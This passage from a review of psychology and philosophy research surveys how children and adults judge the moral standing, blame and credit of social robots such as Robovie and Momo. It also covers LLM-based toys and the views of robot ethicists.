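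The two experiments also involved very different wrongs. Robovie took money from the person judging it and insisted that it was right. Nao described a choice between two terrible outcomes with fictional victims, and in one version it expressed remorse. People could easily blame Robovie more than Nao without having a settled view on whether robots can deserve blame.

A robot's appearance may matter too. Lee and colleagues had Nao do nothing because earlier research had found that people blame a robot more for letting four people die than for sacrificing one to save them, but blame a human more for the sacrifice. In Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, participants saw drawings of the robot in a similar mining story, and this difference between robots and humans appeared when the robot looked mechanical but not when it was humanoid, as Nao is. This suggests that Robovie's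 head and arms may have led Kahn's students to judge it more as they would judge a person.

In their earlier studies, Malle and Scheutz found that about 30% of people outright rejected the idea that a machine could be a moral agent. Among Kahn's students, 35% gave Robovie no accountability. The questions differed, but both results suggest that a sizable minority of people refuse to blame robots, while many others will assign them some blame.

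### Keeping Robovie's secret

In *Will People Keep the Secret of a Humanoid Robot?* (2015), Kahn's group tested whether people would do something small on a robot's behalf, which takes more commitment than rating it from 1 to 7. The 81 adults in the study each spent 20 minutes with a laboratory guide, which was either a highly social Robovie, a person who behaved in the same social way, or a Robovie with only rudimentary social behavior. Each guide asked the visitor to keep a secret. The highly social Robovie, for example, confided a "personal" failing. An experimenter later asked the visitor directly about the secret, with the robot present.

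Among people who met the highly social Robovie, 59% kept the secret, compared with 67% of those who met the person and 11% of those who met the rudimentary Robovie. If the three groups were the same size, each had 27 people, of whom 16, 18 and 3 respectively kept the secret.

The difference between the two versions of Robovie is large, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26 to 70 percentage points on those group sizes. The comparison with the person is much less informative. The researchers found no statistically significant difference, but this doesn't show that people were equally loyal to the robot and the human. The interval runs from 18 points in the robot's favor to 33 points in the person's, so people may have been somewhat more loyal to the robot or far more loyal to the person.

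A nonsignificant result means only that the study did not detect a difference, and a small study can miss a large one. The researchers would have needed about 660 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 7 points. To show that people treat the two nearly alike, they would have had to decide in advance the largest gap that counts as negligible, perhaps 10 points, and then collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit.

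It is also unclear why people kept quiet. The result for the rudimentary robot shows that they do not simply obey any machine that asks for secrecy. But one visitor might say nothing because it would be embarrassing to expose Robovie in its presence, while another might think that telling would betray Robovie's trust. Only the second visitor is acting as if Robovie is owed something. A sociable robot probably makes both reactions more common, so silence alone does not reveal a visitor's reason.

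### Credit for a robot's ideas

If people can blame a robot for a mistake, they may also credit it for a good idea. Gary tested this in four studies for her 2014 dissertation. In the first, 24 adults worked with Robovie on a design task for about half an hour and then answered questions about credit and fairness. In the others, people watched a video of someone working with the robot. Some read that Robovie generated its own behavior, and others read that a person controlled it remotely. They then judged, for example, whether Robovie's name should appear on an award for the design.

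People gave Robovie credit in all four studies. They saw it as more of an agent when they believed that it produced its own behavior, and especially its own speech. In the second study, with 80 adults, they also gave it more credit, but the description they had read made no further detectable difference once Gary accounted for how much agency they saw in Robovie. This fits the idea that people credit a robot because they think it has a mind of its own. However, Gary varied only the description, so the analysis assumes that beliefs about agency lead to credit and not the other way around.

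The finding affects how we should interpret Kahn's hidden-operator experiments. The students who lost $20 might have blamed Robovie less if they had known a person controlled it, although the accountability study did not test this.

In Gary's last study, with 48 adults, people were willing to say that a situation could be unfair to Robovie while also saying that Robovie could not experience unfairness. This looks like moral standing that does not depend on feelings. People already think in a similar way about the dead. Many would call it unfair to leave a dead co-author's name off a paper, although the co-author will never know. The comparison is imperfect because the co-author was once able to care about credit. Still, it shows that people can separate unfairness from the experience of it without a new way of thinking about robots.

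In 2016, Kahn's group tested whether a robot could help people be creative. Forty-eight young adults designed a Zen rock garden, either with encouragement from Robovie or with a self-paced slide presentation. Those with Robovie worked longer and produced almost twice as many creative expressions. The result suggests that a social robot can be a useful partner, but people can benefit from a partner without believing that they owe it anything. The comparison with slides also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the robot itself and how much from having any responsive partner.

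### The new ontological category hypothesis

In a two-page conference paper in 2011, Kahn, Gary and others had suggested that people give mixed answers about robots because social robots are coming to form a new ontological category. They used the term to mean one of the basic kinds into which people sort what exists, such as people, animals and artifacts. Despite the word "ontological", this is a claim about psychology, so it could be true even if every robot is an ordinary machine.

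Kahn compared the new category to the color orange, as his group had already done for AIBO. A painter can mix orange from red and yellow, but we see it as a color of its own. In the same way, a child who will not call Robovie living or nonliving may have a clear idea of what Robovie is but no word for it.

The main evidence is that people attribute properties to robots that don't usually go together. One example is the children's answers in the closet study about Robovie's feelings, its ownership and whether it was alive. The undergraduates in the accountability study split evenly between calling Robovie a technology and calling it something in between, and they blamed it less than a person but more than a vending machine. Kahn and Solace Shen, who had worked on both studies, set out the hypothesis at greater length in a 2017 chapter.

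Kahn and his colleagues expected the new category to develop among children who grow up with social robots. Today's adults learned about people, animals and machines before they met a robot that talks, so they have to fit it into categories they already have. A child who has known such robots from infancy might not need to. The hypothesis therefore offers another explanation for why the 15-year-olds in the closet study granted Robovie less moral standing than the younger children did. Their skepticism may be partly due to their generation, in which case later 15-year-olds would be less skeptical.

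Severson and Carlson had put forward a more cautious version in 2010. They thought the existence of a new category depended on whether children mean what they say about robots. If a child sincerely believes that a robot is not alive but has feelings, the child's basic categories may be changing, but if the child is only pretending, no new category is needed to explain the answer. Severson's experiment with the robot dinosaur Pleo gave some evidence that children are sincere, though they can still draw on old categories when they answer sincerely.

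The psychologist Kara Weisman raised a different objection in 2022. Under the hypothesis, robots are special because they cross the line between animate and inanimate things, but plants, germs and spirits cross it too. A plant is alive but does not walk around or make plans. Germs spread and invade bodies, yet few people think they have feelings. Many people believe spirits have thoughts and wishes but no living body. If people have always been able to think about such things, robots may be one more unusual case in a system that never had only two categories.

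The students' comments in the accountability manual fit Weisman's objection well. One compared Robovie to a parrot that repeats phrases it may not understand, and another called it "a big PC that rolls around on wheels". A third thought that Robovie might prefer some states to others without being happy in them, as a plant does better in the sun. A fourth placed it somewhere between a pet and a friend, but above a dog or a cat because it could talk. All four compared Robovie to familiar things, as we would expect if people were combining old categories. The comparisons do not refute Kahn's hypothesis, however, because people often describe a new kind of thing this way.

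The interview encouraged mixed answers. The interviewer first asked the students how Robovie was like a living being, then how it was like a technology, and only then whether, given everything they had said, it was a living being, a technology or "something in-between". A student who had just listed similarities to both could choose the third answer simply to be consistent. The students answered the same questions about a vending machine and a human, and those answers can show how strong this pressure was. In a fairer test, some people would classify Robovie before discussing it.

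Other tests could show whether children have formed a new category or are mixing old ones. Developmental psychologists often study children's categories by telling them a made-up fact. Suppose a researcher tells a girl that Robovie has "blickets" inside and asks what else has them. If she groups social robots separately, she should expect blickets in Pleo but not in a dog or a laptop. If she is switching between old categories, her answer should depend on the kind of fact. She might extend a fact about Robovie's parts to the laptop, and one about its wishes to the dog.

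Even a clear result would not be enough, because children also group cars together without thinking that cars are a basic kind of being. A basic category should come with its own expectations about which properties go together. Zoe might expect any new social robot to be able to feel lonely and be owned, but never to grow or die, and her expectations should stay the same when the question is reworded.

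By contrast, someone who is simply unsure what Robovie is might answer differently a week later, or change their mind on learning how the robot works. Gary's participants saw less agency in Robovie when they learned that a person was controlling it. But someone with a firm category of social robots could sensibly respond the same way, since a remote-controlled machine might not belong in that category.

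Testing Kahn's prediction about children who grow up with robots requires a comparison across generations. Researchers could repeat the closet study with 9-, 12- and 15-year-olds who have lived with social robots, and follow some of them as they get older. If Kahn is right, these children should classify Robovie more readily than the original children did, and agree with one another more. If they still hesitate, or become just as skeptical by 15, then familiarity with robots has not produced the category he expected.

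## Design worries, later tests and the response in robot ethics, 2011–2026

Many children may grow up giving robots orders, whether or not they come to see robots as a new kind of being. Kahn and colleagues ended the closet paper by imagining a humanoid robot that looks after an eight-year-old boy every day after school. The boy considers the robot one of his best friends. He tells it to bring him a glass of water, then to play cards, then to play the game he wants, and it always obeys.

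### The obedient robot and the robot that objects

Kahn and his co-authors feared that the boy would learn to act as a master with a servant. They worked in a tradition which holds that children learn fairness largely from other children, who refuse to go along and demand their turn. A robot that never refuses gives a child no practice in this. Kahn, Gary and Shen raised the worry again in a 2013 article on children's relationships with current and near-future robots.

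One remedy is a robot that pushes back, as Robovie did when it objected to being put in the closet, claiming to have feelings and to deserve fair treatment. Kahn and colleagues, however, held that robots "currently do not and arguably can never have these qualities", citing Searle, on whom Friedman and Kahn had relied in 1992. Designers therefore seem to have to choose between a robot that children may treat as an object and one that misleads them about itself. Kahn and colleagues offered no solution, suggesting only that people keep describing what is best in human life, such as love, free will or a night under the stars, and hold robot makers to that standard.

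The objection to Robovie's protest depends only on the first half of Kahn's view, that present robots lack feelings. A reader who rejects Searle's argument can still agree that Robovie was not scared of the dark. The second half of his view matters for later machines, because if a future robot could be afraid, its protest would be honest, and an obedient version might really be a servant.

Kahn's two options leave out other designs. A robot could refuse an order without claiming any feelings. It could say, truthfully, that the child agreed to take turns or that hitting it may break its arm. Companies could also avoid making robots humanlike, so that giving one an order is more like pressing a button. In 1992, Friedman and Kahn advised against interfaces that impersonate people. The philosopher Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, recalls arguing against humanoid robots unless they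 bring a clear and morally significant benefit, as they might in therapy.

By 2012 Kahn seems to have thought it too late for that, since "Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now" assumes that people will keep building more sophisticated robots. He told the University of Washington that corporations would choose the most profitable design, and worried that robot nannies might be "dumbing down relationships".

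### Does bossing a robot change how a child treats people?

The case against the obedient robot combines the claim that children who get used to bossing or mistreating a robot will treat people the same way with the claim that robots will take up time children would have spent with each other. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, because a child who is polite to a robot still misses time with friends, including the arguments they would have had.

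Carryover is the weaker of the two worries. Kahn and colleagues supported it with research on violent television and video games, but researchers have long disputed how large those effects are, and shooting a character on a screen is not much like ordering a robot to fetch water. Children also boss dolls and dogs about, and most learn that a classmate is different. Robots are more worrying than dolls because they answer. If a child sees the robot as something like a person, as many did in the closet study, lessons learned with it may transfer more easily to people.

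Later reviews have not settled the question. Deng (2023), in *New Playmates in the Age of Intelligence*, concluded that robots can increase children's social initiative and empathy, but may also harm their social development because robots cannot give suitably candid criticism. Deng called for studies that follow children over time. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, wrote that there was still little data on what happens when children form relationships with AI. A direct test would be to give some families a robot that always obeys and others one that insists on its turn, then compare how the children share with other children some months later.

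### Robots as technological nature

Kahn's worry that robots will displace people has a parallel in his work on nature. He uses the term *technological nature* for technologies that mediate, augment or simulate the natural world, such as live video of a forest or a robot dog. In *Technological Nature* (2011) he argued that these substitutes give people some but not all of nature's benefits. In one of his group's experiments, a window with a view of nature helped people's heart rates recover from mild stress, while a live video of the same view did no better than a blank wall.

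The second part of the thesis is that people adapt to the loss. Each generation takes the environment it meets in childhood as normal, so people who grow up with less nature do not notice what is missing. Kahn calls this environmental generational amnesia.

The thesis predicts that a robot companion will be better than nobody and worse than a human friend. *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (Shen, 2015) describes an experiment by Shahid, Krahmer and Swerts that found roughly this. They had 256 children aged 8 to 12 play a card-guessing game alone, with a friend, or with a talking robot controlled by a person. The children smiled, laughed and gestured more with the robot than alone, but less than with a friend.

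Whether a robot companion harms a child depends on what it replaces, and a child who would otherwise sit alone may benefit from one. The harm is hard to detect because children adapt, and a child who has always had a robot companion may report being content with it. This also makes the claim of harm hard to refute, since contentment could mean either that the robot is good enough or that the child has forgotten what is missing. Researchers would need another measure, such as how well children can settle a quarrel.

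### A robot that did not plead

Solace Shen's dissertation, supervised by Kahn, repairs the main weakness of the closet study, which was that Robovie supplied the children with moral complaints. Shen used a cheap toy robot from a shop, named Momo, with a smartphone for a face. No hidden person controlled it. Sixty children met the robot, and another 60 met the same face and voice on a phone without a body. Half of each group were 8 or 9 years old and half were 14 or 15.

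Momo introduced itself, said that it enjoyed video games and dancing, and told a fart joke. It often misunderstood questions, and Shen made sure that every child saw it fail at least twice. After about eight minutes a young adult who was in on the experiment came in for a book and asked Momo, "How are you?" Momo kept answering as if asked how old it was. After the fifth attempt the visitor complained of frustration, hit Momo on the head with the book and left. Momo looked dazed and reported memory corruption and data loss, but did not say that it was hurt or that the blow was unfair.

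Shen then asked the children whether it was all right to hit Momo, a person, a pet or a basic phone. She applied the same strict test as the closet study, with Comoros as the faraway country where people hit things when frustrated. The table's percentages for the person, pet and phone come from the children who had met the robot.

| Target of the blow | "Not all right", ages 8–9 | "Not all right", ages 14–15 | Strict moral judgment, ages 8–9 | Strict moral judgment, ages 14–15 |
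|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momo as a robot | 100 | 90 | 77 | 30 |
| Momo on a screen | 100 | 57 | 47 | 13 |
| Person | 100 | 100 | 97 | 83 |
| Pet | 100 | 100 | 90 | 83 |
| Basic phone | 70 | 47 | 0 | 0 |

The last row confirms the suspicion about the AIBO garbage question. Most of the younger children said it was not all right to hit an ordinary phone, but none of them gave a moral reason on the phone's behalf that passed the test, whereas most of them gave one on Momo's behalf.

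Many of the children attributed feelings to Momo on their own. Under Shen's broader count, which also accepted appeals to a robot's emotions, 28 of the 30 younger children who met the robot qualified. Of those 28, 71% said that the blow had hurt Momo psychologically. Only 13 of the teenagers qualified, and they reasoned differently. Seven of them appealed to what Shen called artificial emotion, and five to fairness. One child thought it unfair to hit Momo because it had trouble hearing. Many children, then, can think someone has wronged a robot even when it does not beg, although Momo's dazed face and talk of hobbies may have contributed.

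The closet study also found a decline with age, but this one is much steeper and is specific to the robot. Teenagers were nearly as likely as younger children to pass the strict test for a person or a pet, so their lower score for Momo cannot come from a general difficulty in explaining moral judgments. Shen found no sign that experience with robots affected either age group. This is evidence against Kahn's idea that familiarity will make children more accepting, but it is weak because the children averaged less than 3 on a 12-point scale of experience with robots.

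Kahn and colleagues had treated children's willingness to let people sell Robovie as a limit on its moral standing, but Shen's results for pets suggest that accepting a sale does not imply such a limit. Of the children who met Momo as a robot, 7% of the younger group and none of the teenagers objected to owning and selling it. For a pet, the figures were 3% and 7%, although nearly all these children thought it wrong to hit a pet.

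The groups differed more on experimentation. Among the younger children, 55% said it would not be all right to test a new kind of medical wave on Momo, and 90% said the same of a pet. Among teenagers, the figures were 3% and 67%. Most of the teenagers who thought it wrong to hit the robot did not think it wrong to experiment on it.

### Adults and the wider range of AI

Adults who have only read about robots grant them much less moral standing. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) showed 975 American adults pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 14 AI systems and 12 other things. Each person saw half of the list and rated from 0 to 100 how wrong it would be to harm each one and how much moral concern it deserved. The averages for AI ran from 18 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner to 36 for Jennie, a robot puppy. Every AI system scored below an ant. A rock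 scored 12 and an adult human 95.

This differs sharply from the near equality between AIBO and a living dog that Melson's team found in children. Part of the difference probably comes from age and from participants never having met the robot. The order of the scores fits the earlier work better. The robot puppy and Sophia, a humanoid, scored higher than ChatGPT and Siri, much as Momo fared better with a body than without one. Across the AI systems, how much people thought a system could feel predicted its moral score more than twice as strongly as how much they thought it could plan and act.

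The ratings do not show why people thought harm was wrong. A river and a corporation also scored higher than every AI system, and presumably few people based their rating of the river on its feelings. Some of Jennie's 36 points may likewise reflect sympathy for an owner who depends on the puppy for comfort. The structural-developmental interview was meant to separate such reasons, which two sliding scales cannot do.

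In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They asked respondents to assume that AI systems had experiences such as pleasure and pain. Most people in both groups wanted such systems to be accountable for their actions and to treat others well. Respondents gave moderate support to protections, such as the kind of care a pet receives, and the least support to freedoms and political rights such as voting.

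The children in the closet study had also been more willing to protect Robovie from harm than to let it vote. Dreksler's respondents answered similarly when told to imagine machines with real experiences, so people can refuse a robot the vote without doubting that it can suffer. Both groups in the survey were also divided over whether to protect the welfare of such systems for its own sake, so many people would apparently not grant moral standing even to a machine that could feel.

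### The children who turned on their toys

By 2025 companies were selling something close to the obedient companion Kahn had imagined. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, observed eight children aged 6 to 11 at Kahn's university in two sessions in October 2025. The children played with three plush toys that conversed using language models, the technology behind chatbots. They began much as Kahn's participants had, asking the toys' names and birthdays, saying "please", and in one case hugging a toy that had announced its favorite number.

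Then the toys began to lose track of stories and keep talking when the children interrupted. They stopped only at the exact phrase "go to sleep". One boy complained that his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Children shook the toys, banged one on the head, called them ugly and dumb, and joked about throwing one into the ocean. One boy said repeatedly that he wanted to kill Grok, a toy rocket, which misheard him and answered cheerfully about rocks. The toys responded to insults with compliments and apologies, and the teasing got worse.

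Dangol and colleagues think the lack of consequences encouraged the children, and they ask how toys might set boundaries or signal discomfort. These two suggestions fall on different sides of Kahn's dilemma. A toy can set a boundary by ending the game, without making a false claim, but if it signals discomfort it is claiming to feel something, as Robovie did.

The explanation is plausible but untested, because no group had a toy that resisted. Preschoolers thumped a stuffed dog that did not respond, and the children in this study were also annoyed by toys that did not work. Children also do not always become rougher with time. Shen's review describes a study by Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan in which toddlers spent five months with a small humanoid in their daycare center and increasingly treated it as they treated one another, hugging it and putting a blanket on it.

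The children's behavior with the toys contrasts with what children said about Momo. Every 8- and 9-year-old in Shen's study condemned an adult who hit a malfunctioning robot out of frustration, but about ten years later children of about that age were banging on a malfunctioning toy. The comparison is rough, since a child may hit a toy to get it working, and Dangol's team did not ask whether the children thought this was wrong. Still, it is easier to condemn a stranger for hitting a robot than to be patient with a toy that does not respond. Interviews like Kahn's record the moral standing children grant a robot when someone else mistreats it, which may be more than they grant it in their own play.

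In an exercise where children finished comic strips, some imagined holding the toys to account. One boy put Grok in water as a "timeout" for not listening. When a toy in a comic gave away a secret, one child threw it in the trash and another wanted it to apologize. This reverses the study in which adults kept Robovie's secret, because here the child expects loyalty. The responses are evidence that some children readily blame a toy, but they offer little evidence about whether the children think they could wrong it.

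### What robot ethicists make of the evidence

Kahn studies the moral standing people grant to robots. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence matters to the question of what robots are owed. Nyholm cites Kahn's group for the view that social robots should be capable of mimicry and reciprocity, and sorts the positions on robots' moral standing into four kinds.

On the most traditional view, a robot has moral standing only if it has properties such as the capacity to feel. People's opinions do not determine whether it has that standing, which fits Kahn's distinction between psychological and ontological claims. Vincent Müller argues that mistreating a robot can wrong its owner but cannot wrong the robot, any more than it could a toaster. Some children in Shen's study took a similar view. Of the 120 children, 60 did not judge that hitting Momo wronged Momo. Thirty-six of those 60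 still rated the act 5 or more on a 9-point scale of seriousness, and all 36 gave reasons about the welfare of people.

John Danaher argues that if a robot consistently behaves like beings with moral standing, we should give it moral consideration, whatever happens inside it. Here too, children's opinions are irrelevant, except as a sign of how convincing the behavior is. Robovie would not qualify anyway, because a hidden person chose much of what it did. Carissa Véliz rejects this approach and calls machines without feelings "moral zombies", however well they behave.

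Robert Sparrow holds that what we do to robots can represent something morally bad, so kicking a robot dog reflects poorly on the person who kicks it. Kahn's evidence matters here because what an act expresses depends partly on what the person believes the robot is. A child who believes Robovie is terrified and shuts it in the closet anyway is willing to frighten someone. This is a fault in the child's character, and it does not imply that anyone has a moral obligation to Robovie.

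Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel defend the relational view, the only one in which people's responses to a robot are directly relevant to its moral standing. On this view, the question is whether people relate to the robot in ways that bring it into the moral community. Part of the view's appeal is that anyone can observe how people treat a robot, whereas consciousness is hard to define, let alone detect.

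The relational view has a problem, however, because people respond to the same robot differently. Most 8-year-olds thought that hitting Momo wronged it, while most 14-year-olds did not. A relational theorist has to say whose response counts, and why. Choosing the better-informed group would bring back the question of what the robot is really like, since that is what the group knows more about. People who shut a human being out of their community also still have obligations to that person, which suggests that moral standing does not come from acceptance alone.

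Some philosophers instead draw a conclusion about minds. According to a description of robophilosophy research at Aarhus University, people accept robots as social partners and even attribute moral standing to them. On this view, if these reactions are sincere, they count against the traditional idea that self-consciousness, freedom, intentionality and moral autonomy must occur together. Clark would dispute that the reactions are sincere, since on his account people are responding to a character that the robot depicts. But even sincere reactions would show only that people's concepts allow something to have some of these properties without the others. A child, for example, can sincerely believe that a robot has feelings but no freedom, and be wrong about the feelings.
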